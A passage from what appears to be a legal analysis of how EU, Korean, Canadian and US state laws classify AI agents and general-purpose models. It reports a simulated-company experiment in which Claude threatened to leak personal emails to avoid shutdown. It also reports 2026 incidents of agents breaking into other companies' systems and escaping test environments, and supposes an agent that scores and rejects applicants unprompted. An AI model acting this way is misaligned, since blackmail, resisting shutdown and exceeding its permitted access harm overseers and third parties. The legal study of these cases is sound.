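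Small changes can also add up. Suppose an assessment allows the gap between men's and women's chances of reaching the shortlist to grow by two percentage points, and each monthly retraining adds half a point. No update exceeds the limit if the vendor compares each version with the previous one, but the fifth does if the vendor compares it with the version it originally assessed. Article 3(23) refers to the initial assessment, which favours the second method, but its phrase "a change" could mean a single update. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check on the combined effect of small updates, though this would add to companies' costs.

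Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats this as a version of an old philosophical question about when an object stops being the same object. The main example is software that sorts a hospital's emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of disease among older people, the provider retrains the software every night for about a month, adds constraints to reduce age disparities and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes outside the provider's direct oversight. The provider insists that it is the same system because its accuracy has remained stable, but many clinicians disagree.

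Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same if it keeps its function, the requirements that define proper functioning, and the level at which it meets them. The new constraints and explanations changed the requirements, so the hospital has a different system unless the provider had planned for these changes. This is a useful correction to the provider's argument, because an assessment covers more than accuracy. But the test is too strict if taken literally, since an update that made the software fairer would also change the level and so create a new system. A regulator would need to decide how much variation to tolerate, and in which direction.

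In Ferrario's example, a provider has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions. If engineers at one institution substantially modify its copy, that institution may become the provider of "that specific AI system", while the original company remains responsible for the other eleven. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test of its own for when two copies count as the same system. An investigator who finds a fault at one institution would therefore lack a clear rule for deciding whether the finding applies to the others.

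A system can also become less reliable without changing. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and other programs use that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic and set alarms on the ward. A planned update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the other programs now receive estimates outside the range their makers tested, and the alarms may work less well. This new risk comes from the connection between several systems, while the Act's test is whether a system has been modified.

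General assistants are harder still, because Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification by comparing the changed system with its initial conformity assessment, and an assistant outside the high-risk category has never had one. Its maker can connect it to mailboxes, give it a memory or let it operate a browser without substantially modifying it under the Act. The maker only has to check whether the assistant's intended purpose now includes a listed use. Yet a new tool may change what customers do with the assistant far more than retraining would. For example, an assistant that used to draft rejection letters can read every application once its maker connects it to the applicant database.

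Agents may also behave differently without any update, as they build up memory and adjust to feedback. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This conclusion is demanding but logical, because a provider that cannot tell whether an agent has moved outside the limits it was assessed for cannot show that the agent still complies.

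### Developers and deployers elsewhere

Colorado's laws give developers and deployers separate duties that can apply at the same time, rather than passing one role from company to company in this way. Under the 2024 Act, a customer became a developer only if it "intentionally and substantially" modified a system, meaning it deliberately made a change that created a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Marta's request did not change the assistant, so the furniture company would have been a deployer, not a developer.

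The 2024 Act would also have excused many deployers with fewer than fifty employees from writing an impact assessment, but only if they used the system for the purposes its developer had disclosed. The furniture company would have lost this exemption by using the system for hiring despite an exclusion for that use, and would then have had to assess a product it knew very little about.

Colorado's 2026 statute, Senate Bill 26-189, is more lenient toward makers of general-purpose technology. A maker that has excluded hiring as a use does not take on a developer's duties just because a customer uses the product to rank applicants. It is less clear whether a maker that advertises its assistant "for any office task" has those duties, because they extend to licensed uses, and a license for every office task arguably covers hiring.

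The furniture company's duties under Colorado's law depend on whether the ranking materially influenced the decision, as it did for the 55 applicants who got no interview. Even a small employer can give most of the required notices and explanations without knowing how the model works. Colorado's duties are therefore easier for the furniture company to meet than the EU's, but they give applicants less assurance that anyone has tested the assistant.

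In Colorado, too, if Marta uses the assistant secretly, the owner cannot give notice of it or explain its part in a rejection afterwards. If the maker has no developer duties for hiring, it does not have to give the company documentation on the assistant's limitations, so the company has to explain the result without that documentation.

Under South Korea's Act, AI business operators either develop and provide AI or use a developer's AI to offer products or services. The Act defines "users" as those who receive such products or services, and "affected persons" as those whose lives, safety or rights the AI significantly affects. A recruitment agency that sells screening with another company's model is an operator. A furniture company that uses an AI assistant to help fill its own vacancy looks like a user on the statute's wording. The high-impact duties fall on operators. The applicants would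 be affected persons in both cases, but of the two companies, only the agency would owe them duties as an operator.

Under the ministry's guideline, the assistant would probably not be high-impact anyway, because Marta chose to ask for five names and the owner chose among them.

Canada's AIDA would have given separate duties to those who built a high-impact system, those who made it available and those who managed its operation. ISED expected builders to address risks of harm and bias and to document the system's proper uses and limits. Suppliers would have had to consider how customers might use the system and make sure customers understood any restrictions. Operators would have had to use it as indicated, reduce its risks and monitor it.

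Under this scheme, a builder would have kept its duties even if an operator failed in its own, and the operator would not have had to reconstruct the builder's work. But if the maker had excluded hiring as a use, the assistant would probably not have been high-impact, and only the duties for general-purpose systems would have applied. It is doubtful that the furniture company would have had any of those, since its only connection with the assistant was an office subscription and one employee's use of it.

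## Agents that choose their own steps

Marta chose the legally significant step herself when she asked the office assistant for a shortlist, but an agent can take that step without being asked. Tests based on what the provider intended, or on what the customer did with the product, do not fit that case well.

Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which an agent's steps strayed far from its goal. Anthropic placed Claude in a simulated company, let it read the internal email and gave it a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the managers planned to shut the agent down. It reasoned that it could not pursue its goal offline, so it threatened to disclose personal information from the emails unless the managers cancelled the shutdown. Anyone describing the agent's purpose in advance would have written down this harmless goal.

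### The Commission's position

Agents are "not a separate category of AI under the AI Act", according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from its help desk for companies. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. The Commission therefore considers the Act's existing definitions of systems and models sufficient. Providers of high-risk agents will have to meet the same requirements, from the same dates, as providers of other high-risk systems. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities already apply to agents, and the Commission says providers may have to build in safeguards to comply.

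The word "typically" leaves some doubt. The Commission says it cannot be more precise because people use "agent" for different things. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). According to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, her first views prompted questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. The question hardly matters for a product on sale, since customers need some interface to use it. It could matter for an agent that a company runs only in its own laboratory, because a bare model cannot be high-risk under the Act.

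The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Its AI Office has invited bids for a contract to provide technical help with AI safety, and one part of the contract concerns the safety and security of agents.

Nannini and colleagues also think that the existing categories apply. On their reading, an agent's field of application decides whether it is high-risk, not its architecture. Most current agents consist of a language model that can call other programs. Such an agent is high-risk if it screens CVs, but if it summarises meeting notes, its provider has only transparency duties, even though the technology is identical. They sort agents by their field, the actions they take outside their own software, and the people whose rights those actions affect.

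This is a sound account of Article 6, but a provider can apply it only if it knows the field in which its agent will be used. Some companies sell platforms on which customers can build almost any agent. According to Nannini and colleagues, these companies can either exclude employment, credit, health care and similar fields, both in their contracts and technically, or design for the most demanding use they can foresee. Designing for the most demanding use is prudent, but it goes beyond what Article 3(12) requires for classification, since foreseeable misuse lies outside a system's intended purpose.

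Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that a field fixed in advance can track an agent's risk at all. They describe the Act as "artifact-centric", meaning that it regulates separate technical objects on the assumption that their risks can be identified before release. An agent's risk also depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions. Suppose a company gives an agent that answers customers' emails access to its personnel files. The agent's stated purpose and the provider's legal duties stay the same, but the agent can now do much more damage.

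Gardhouse and colleagues welcome paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines as "much-needed clarity". They say it was unclear before the draft whether a provider could avoid the high-risk category just by describing an agent's purpose narrowly, or whether authorities could look at how people used the agent. Paragraph 12 only partly settles this question. It makes vague descriptions count against the provider, but the authority still reads the provider's documents and not the agent's activity logs.

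Nannini and colleagues want providers to draw up an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is a reasonable amount of work for an agent with four tools, but the provider of an agent that can open any web page and fill in any form would first have to restrict its tools, because the inventory would otherwise be endless. The paper gives the example of an email agent that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

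The same paper also suggests classifying an agent's steps while it is running. A company would arrange possible actions in a four-level hierarchy: field (such as hiring), business process, type of decision and individual action. When the agent proposes an action, the software would look up its risks and determine whether a person must approve it first. This check could catch an unplanned ranking before it affected anyone. But the Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, so the provider of an office agent outside that category can leave the check out.

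### Several agents as one system

Companies often divide work among several agents. Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The paragraph extends this rule to agents that act together, as long as their linked actions serve "an intended high-risk purpose". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the example of agents that supply data to a decision-making system. Another firm, Arthur Cox, also reads the high-risk purpose as a requirement.

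Under paragraph 76, procedural and preparatory functions linked to a high-risk system can keep their exemption if they are "genuinely separable" from it and do not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of a person's case.

Paragraph 90, in the chapter on the Article 6(3) filter, denies the filter to a system if its outputs, together with those of other systems, materially influence a decision within a listed use, or if it is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". The second condition does not mention influence on a decision or a high-risk purpose.

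Suppose a company sells three linked agents for recruitment. The first files CVs in a searchable database, the second scores each applicant against the job description, and the third books interviews with the applicants a recruiter picks using the scores. In the Commission's examples, a system that only files CVs or only books interviews is exempt, but one that scores applicants is high-risk.

| Agent | On its own | Under paragraphs 75 and 76 | Under a literal reading of paragraph 90 |
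|---|---|---|---|
| Files CVs | Exempt | High-risk, because it feeds the scoring agent | No exemption |
| Scores applicants | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Books interviews | Exempt | Exempt if it is genuinely separable | No exemption |

The booking agent might be separable, since it runs after the recruiter has chosen and its output does not affect the scores. But agents that work together often share a memory. The booking system in the Commission's example lets candidates ask for a sign language interpreter or extra time. If the scoring agent can read those requests, information about applicants' disabilities may affect their scores, and the booking agent is no longer separable. The provider therefore has to examine both what each agent does and which data it can read.

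The difference between paragraphs 75 and 90 is clearer if the company replaces the scoring agent with one that sends each applicant a personal acknowledgement, a task the Commission also considers exempt. Under paragraph 75, the three agents keep their exemptions because none of them evaluates anybody and together they do not influence who gets the job. Under a literal reading of paragraph 90, they lose their exemptions because each belongs to an agentic system, even though a single program that performed all three tasks would be exempt.

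The Commission can hardly have wanted that result, and an apparent cross-reference error supports this. Paragraph 90 refers to paragraph 72, which is about the difference between people and companies, but the reference only makes sense if it means paragraph 75. In that case, the condition about a high-risk purpose should apply in paragraph 90 as well. Even on the literal reading, the filter matters only for systems with a listed use, so agents that together book business trips would remain outside the high-risk category.

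BSA, the software industry association, criticized these paragraphs in a September 2026 paper, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems...*. It mainly objects that a company with a low-risk product could take on high-risk duties because another company further down the supply chain built the product into a hiring tool. BSA thinks Article 25 already deals with this by making the company that changes the use responsible. It also calls the standards in paragraph 76 unworkable and says that "material influence" has no reliable boundary, so the combined system might grow to include an entire business process.

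This is overstated as an objection to paragraph 75. That paragraph classifies the combination, which does not by itself make the supplier of a calendar agent the provider of someone else's recruitment suite.

BSA has a better case against paragraph 90, under which the component "will still be classified as high-risk". The calendar agent's supplier has to classify it before release, without knowing whether a customer will connect it to a scoring agent. The Commission could solve this by applying paragraph 90 only to the combined system and stating who that system's provider is. BSA's complaint about "genuinely separable" is also fair, and the shared-memory example shows why companies would need a more precise test.

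In the same paper, BSA went further than in its earlier consultation response and asked the Commission to delete the sentence about "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" uses from paragraph 12. BSA argues that no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system. This argument is stronger for agents, because the provider would have to predict the agent's choices as well as the customer's. But under paragraph 12, the provider needs only to set consistent limits, not to guarantee that no customer or agent will break them.

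Neither BSA nor the Commission deals with combinations that nobody designed. Paragraph 75 refers to components that someone has "configured" for a listed use. An agent with internet access can find another company's scoring service and send it CVs on its own. The scoring service is high-risk because of its own purpose, but no one configured the two to work together, so paragraph 75 probably does not make the agent part of a high-risk system.

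### "Fill this vacancy"

Suppose the owner of the furniture company gives a general agent access to the firm's mailbox and calendar and to several job sites, and tells it to "fill this vacancy". The owner expects some help with the paperwork. The agent decides on its own to score all sixty applicants, then rejects most of them and schedules five interviews.

Scoring is the most obvious listed use here, but the agent may carry out another one first. The Commission's draft guidelines discuss most of the steps such an agent might take, and small differences in how it takes them determine whether a use is high-risk. The table uses the Commission's examples, except for the high-risk version of booking interviews, which comes from Nannini and colleagues.

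| Step | Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the job description | A person has already listed the tasks and the skills required | The agent works out the required skills itself |
| Placing the advertisement | On a website whose content suits the job | Shown to people whom the agent selects by their characteristics |
| Finding more candidates | No example | Searching job sites and CV databases for matching people |
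| Checking applicants | Confirming a professional qualification in an official register | Compiling a risk score from records and social media |
| Choosing whom to interview | No example | Scoring or ranking |
| Booking interviews | By when people are free | By applicants' attributes |

The first row matters most for an agent. The Commission considers a system high-risk if it comes up with the qualifications required for a job, because those qualifications help determine who gets it. An agent whose owner writes only "fill this vacancy" has to work out the required skills itself. It might add "five years' experience" to the advertisement and so exclude younger people before anyone applies.

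In the EU, however, the law classifies the product, not the individual steps the agent chooses. If the provider sold the agent for recruitment, the agent was high-risk from the start, even if it never scored anyone. The same is true under paragraph 12 if the provider sold it for all kinds of office work without excluding hiring. In both cases, the provider should already have assessed how the agent evaluates people.

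If the provider consistently excluded hiring as a use, the owner's instruction matters more than the agent's choice. Filling a vacancy requires choosing among the applicants, so an owner who delegates the whole task also delegates the selection. The owner has arguably given the agent a recruitment purpose, and the provider's duties may then pass to the owner under Article 25.

The hardest case is one in which the provider forbids the agent to evaluate applicants but, relying on the Article 6(3) filter, offers it for clerical work in hiring. The owner respects this and asks only for interviews to be booked by Friday, but there are sixty applicants and ten free slots. The instruction does not cover the shortage, so the agent reads the CVs, scores them and invites the top ten. The provider did not intend this, and the owner did not ask for it. It also fits awkwardly within the definition of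 foreseeable misuse, because Article 3(13) refers to predictable human behaviour and interaction with other systems, whereas here the agent made the choice itself.

One provision might still apply. A system with a listed use cannot benefit from the filter if it "performs profiling", and scoring people by their CVs is profiling. This test depends on what the system does, regardless of what anyone intended. But in paragraph 111 of the draft, the Commission tells providers to ask whether the system is "intended to be used" to evaluate people. The two tests nearly always give the same result for conventional software, but this agent would lose its exemption under the statute's wording and might keep it under the Commission's.

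The statute's wording works better for agents because it gives providers more reason to limit an agent's access than an exemption based only on intention would. A single run that the provider did not foresee can make a product high-risk, but the provider can prevent such runs, so the rule is less harsh than it may seem. A booking agent needs names, email addresses and free hours, and it cannot score CVs that it cannot open.

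Colorado law would apply to the employer even though the agent itself chose to score applicants. The scores determined which ten people got an interview, so they materially influenced the decision under the 2026 statute. Under the 2024 Act, the agent would have been high-risk as deployed, because its scores were a substantial factor in the decision. The employer must tell applicants about a covered tool before using it, but this employer would learn that it had used one only afterwards, and only if it checked what the agent did. An employer that gives agents any hiring work would do well to give the notice in every case.

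South Korea's guideline covers hiring only when it is fully automated. The fifty applicants who got no interview dealt only with the agent, but the owner will choose among the other ten. Whether the process is fully automated therefore depends on whether the ministry considers the whole procedure or each applicant's part in it. Either way, the furniture company would probably not have an operator's duties. The agent's provider would have to review in advance whether its product is high-impact, but could conclude in good faith that an agent meant to book interviews is not.

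Under Canada's draft, the agent's classification would have depended on whether employment decisions could reasonably be among its intended uses. A provider that had excluded those decisions could have argued that they were not. The draft's separate duties for general-purpose systems would have helped more because they included monitoring after release, which might have shown the provider that its agents were scoring applicants.

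### Autonomy as a criterion

None of the four laws mentions agents in its definition of the high-risk category. The EU and South Korean Acts refer to varying levels of autonomy when they define an AI system, but this only helps determine which software the Acts can cover. Being more autonomous does not by itself move a system into the high-risk category.

Autonomy matters in some detailed rules, such as South Korea's guideline and California's rules on automated decisions, but there it means that no person takes a real part in a decision. Colorado's draft rules treat human review only as evidence.

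An agent is also autonomous in the sense that it chooses its own steps. A system can have either kind of autonomy without the other. South Korea's guideline would cover a simple program that rejects every applicant below a fixed score, because no human is involved in the decision, even though the program doesn't choose its own steps. The guideline probably would not cover an agent that decides on its own initiative to score sixty people and then gives the owner a list, because a person still makes the decision.

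The EU Act considers autonomy in two places, though neither makes an agent high-risk. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 7 also requires the Commission to consider, among other factors, how autonomously a system acts before adding a use to Annex III. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI do not use autonomy as a test. Gardhouse and colleagues note that these laws place their heavier duties on large developers, which may leave out highly capable agents from smaller companies.

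### The incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents entered the computer systems of unrelated companies. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies during a test, using credentials that it took to be within the scope of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Unlike the agent that was supposed to book interviews, the Claude and Gemini models were doing the kind of work their companies had assigned them, but against the wrong targets.

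None of the four laws would have put these agents in its stricter category beforehand, because none lists breaking into computers among the uses that qualify. The EU's product route would not have covered them either, because they were not safety components of any product. The EU's high-risk duties had not yet taken effect, but they would not have applied to these agents anyway.

The EU Act also has a problem with timing, because a provider classifies a system before placing it on the market or putting it into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around those two events. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before either event, but not testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory test that reaches real companies by mistake does not clearly count as either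 excluded testing or real-world testing.

South Korea's definition applies only to AI used in one of the ten areas, and testing a model's hacking ability is not one of them. Both Colorado statutes require a consequential decision about a person, and the agents made none. Canada's proposed duties for general-purpose systems might have applied to a released product built on the same models, but would not have made the test agents high-impact.

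If a water company used an agent to look for weaknesses in its own network and the agent shut down a pumping station, the agent might meet South Korea's statutory definition, as might a coding agent with access to a waterworks' live software. But the ministry's guideline would probably exclude the water company's agent because it was testing the waterworks, not running it. In the EU, the exclusion for components used solely for cybersecurity would probably keep it out of the high-risk category. Neither Colorado's statutes nor Canada's draft would cover it.

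Some law may still have applied to the incidents. The European Commission relies on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks lasts from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. A spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place". The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report under the Act on an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it was still unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

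## Separate rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted systems by use, but a model that other companies can build into a hiring tool, a video game or a chatbot has no single use. ChatGPT came out during the negotiations, and lawmakers later added separate rules for such models, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount.

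South Korea's Act and the drafts of Canada's AIDA also have separate rules for general-purpose models. Colorado has no such rules, but California and New York do. Most of these laws rely at least partly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### What every model provider must do in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act gives the provider of any general-purpose model four duties. It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that want to build it into their own systems. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source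 models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

These duties mostly require the provider to share information, and none requires it to make the model safe. They help a software company that licenses a model for a recruitment tool and has to assess that tool, but do little for a business like the twelve-person furniture company, which only subscribes to a finished assistant.

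The Act defines general-purpose models without a numerical threshold, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines add one. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider itself only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. A vendor that adjusts a licensed model using a few thousand CVs uses far less compute than that, so it is responsible for its hiring tool but not for the model.

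### The systemic-risk tier

The Act places further duties on providers of the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these models' capabilities that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on them. The effect may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Foreseeable harm can therefore help establish systemic risk, whereas foreseeable misuse does not make an ordinary system high-risk.

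Under Article 51, a model belongs to this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each running at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would take about 29 days to perform that many operations.

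The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, test results, autonomy, number of users and the tools it can use. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

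Article 55 requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The Code of Practice

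The Act gives few details on how to do any of this. Those are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

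According to the recitals to the European Union's July 2026 amendments, codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, though providers may rely on a code that has passed an official assessment. The AI Office can therefore still find that a signatory broke the law.

Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model could help someone carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials, for instance by giving a novice expert guidance.
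- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably.
- Cyber offence: the model could enable large or sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could deceive or persuade large numbers of people, or people who make important decisions, in ways that distort their beliefs or behaviour.

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, test the model against that level, and send the AI Office a report before release. Under the Code, they must update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, whereas the high-risk rules require a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification.

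The Code covers agents through its testing requirements. A language model on its own can only produce text, so testing it without tools would show only whether it can describe a cyberattack. Signatories must test the model under the conditions in which they expect people to use it, including with its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, act and read the results in a loop). For example, a tester might give the model a command line and a small network of dummy computers, and count how many it breaks into. The model is then working as an agent, and the result counts towards the assessment of the model's risk.

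Giving a model new tools can also make its risk assessment out of date. Suppose a provider tests its model with a search engine and a calculator, then releases a version that operates a browser and sends email. The weights may be identical, but the earlier tests no longer match how people use the model. A provider following the Code would have to revisit its assessment, but the high-risk rules would not require anyone to do so if the agent had no listed use.

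Gardhouse and colleagues find relatively little in the Act itself on the malicious misuse of agents, whereas the Code requires extensive prevention and cybersecurity measures. They also worry that providers' discretion and the industry's role in writing standards could weaken the constraints on agents. The Code supports both points, because it requires substantial work but the provider defines the acceptable level of risk and runs most of the tests.

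The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of one of the Code's commitments, explains that signatories must assign four roles within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements could make it harder for managers to overlook a bad test result, but they don't define which results are bad enough to stop a release.

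The indirect route has two limits. The tests cover the agents a model provider can foresee, but not every product other companies build, and they are designed to detect large-scale harm. A provider could run every evaluation in the Code without learning that its model, when connected to a calendar and sixty CVs, scores applicants without being asked.

### Who supervises the assistant and its model

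The AI Office has always supervised general-purpose models under the Act, while national authorities supervise most systems. This division is awkward for products such as ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the system, so the European Union rewrote Article 75 in July 2026. The AI Office is now exclusively responsible for a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both. It is also responsible for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

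National authorities still supervise several kinds of system even when the same company made both the model and the system: products under Annex I safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. Hiring tools are not among these exceptions, so the AI Office would supervise a recruitment tool that Google built on Gemini and sold, but a national authority would supervise an identical tool that a start-up built on Gemini.

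The AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. It can demand documents and inspect business premises. If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, the provider reports it to the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a violation can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office must reply within four months saying whether it intends to act.

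The new rule is sensible where a fault could lie in either the model or the product, because one authority can examine both. It is less convenient when the deployer is an outside customer, because the AI Office's exclusive competence covers deployers only if they belong to the provider's corporate group. The AI Office would therefore supervise the maker of the furniture company's assistant, while a national authority would supervise the furniture company.

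Suppose the furniture company's owner had told Marta to make shortlists with the assistant. If the assistant's maker is still the provider, the AI Office is in charge. If the furniture company has become the provider under Article 25, the model and the system have different providers, and the case appears to belong to the national authority. The authorities may therefore have to decide who the provider is, the hardest question in the case, before they know which of them should investigate. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that agents complicate this division between authorities and could delay intervention.

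A change of model can also move a product from one supervisor to another. A national authority supervises a software company's assistant if the company licenses the model from a competitor. If the company later switches to its own model, the AI Office takes over, even if customers notice no difference. Article 75 does not specify who supervises an assistant that lets customers choose between the maker's model and a competitor's.

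### South Korea's high-performance AI

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree. These duties apply whether or not a system has a listed use. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

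The Enforcement Decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The system must also use the most advanced AI technology and pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. When the Act took effect in January 2026, the ministry reportedly knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all three conditions.

The further conditions make the Korean test almost the reverse of the EU's, where high compute creates a presumption that the provider has to rebut. In South Korea, high compute only makes a system eligible, and someone still has to establish that it is advanced and dangerous enough. An operator could therefore train a model well above 10^26 operations and argue that its risks are too limited for Article 32 to apply. Unlike the European Commission, the ministry also has no evident way under Article 32 to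 cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

The Korean wording also attaches the duties to "systems", although compute is a property of the model. If a company builds an agent on another company's model, the agent has the same cumulative compute as that model. The statute does not specify how much of the safety work the agent's maker must then do, and the maker may know nothing about the model's training.

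### Canada's general-purpose systems

In its 2023 amendments to AIDA, Canada's government defined a general-purpose system as one designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including some "not contemplated during the system's development". The definition had no compute threshold and covered both systems and the models they contained.

Before releasing such a system, a company would have had to assess the harm that could result from its intended and other reasonably foreseeable uses. It would have had to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, test whether its measures worked, and describe the system's capabilities and limitations in plain language. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company would also have had to make its best efforts to ensure people could recognise the output as coming from AI. Monitoring would have continued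 after release.

These duties suit a general office assistant better than those in any other law compared here, because the company would have had to account for the assistant's foreseeable use in hiring, however it described the product.

The drawback of this definition is its breadth. A small company's writing assistant can serve many fields and purposes, so the company would have had duties comparable to those of developers of the most powerful models. Regulations could have adjusted the burden, but the government never wrote them. The definition is also ambiguous in some cases. A coding agent used by banks, hospitals and game studios could be described as serving many fields or a single purpose.

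### Colorado, California and New York

Neither of Colorado's statutes has a compute threshold or requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI trained a model that could attack a power grid, Colorado's rules would apply only if someone also used it for decisions such as who gets a loan.

Unlike Colorado, California has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained or begun training such a model.

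These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

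California's law also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments before releasing a frontier model. The developer must report separately to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. This second requirement covers agents that a company runs only for its own research, which the EU's high-risk rules usually do not cover.

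SB 53 was narrower by the time it passed. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold. The analysis also lists the deadlines for incident reports, which are 15 days in most cases and 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

California said OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, one of the first incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies, because it fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Broadly, a reportable incident involves injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, so a serious break-in at a software company can fall outside the rule. State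 senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have accepted Wiener's stricter earlier bill.

New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also focuses on large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank. CSIS notes that both RAISE and SB 53 impose duties only on model developers, so a company that builds an agent on someone else's frontier model has no duties under either law, however much freedom it gives the agent. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

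California may soon go further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, independent testing at every stage, and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If adopted, the baseline standards would make the 10^26 threshold less important because they would apply to every company.

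### How well compute measures risk

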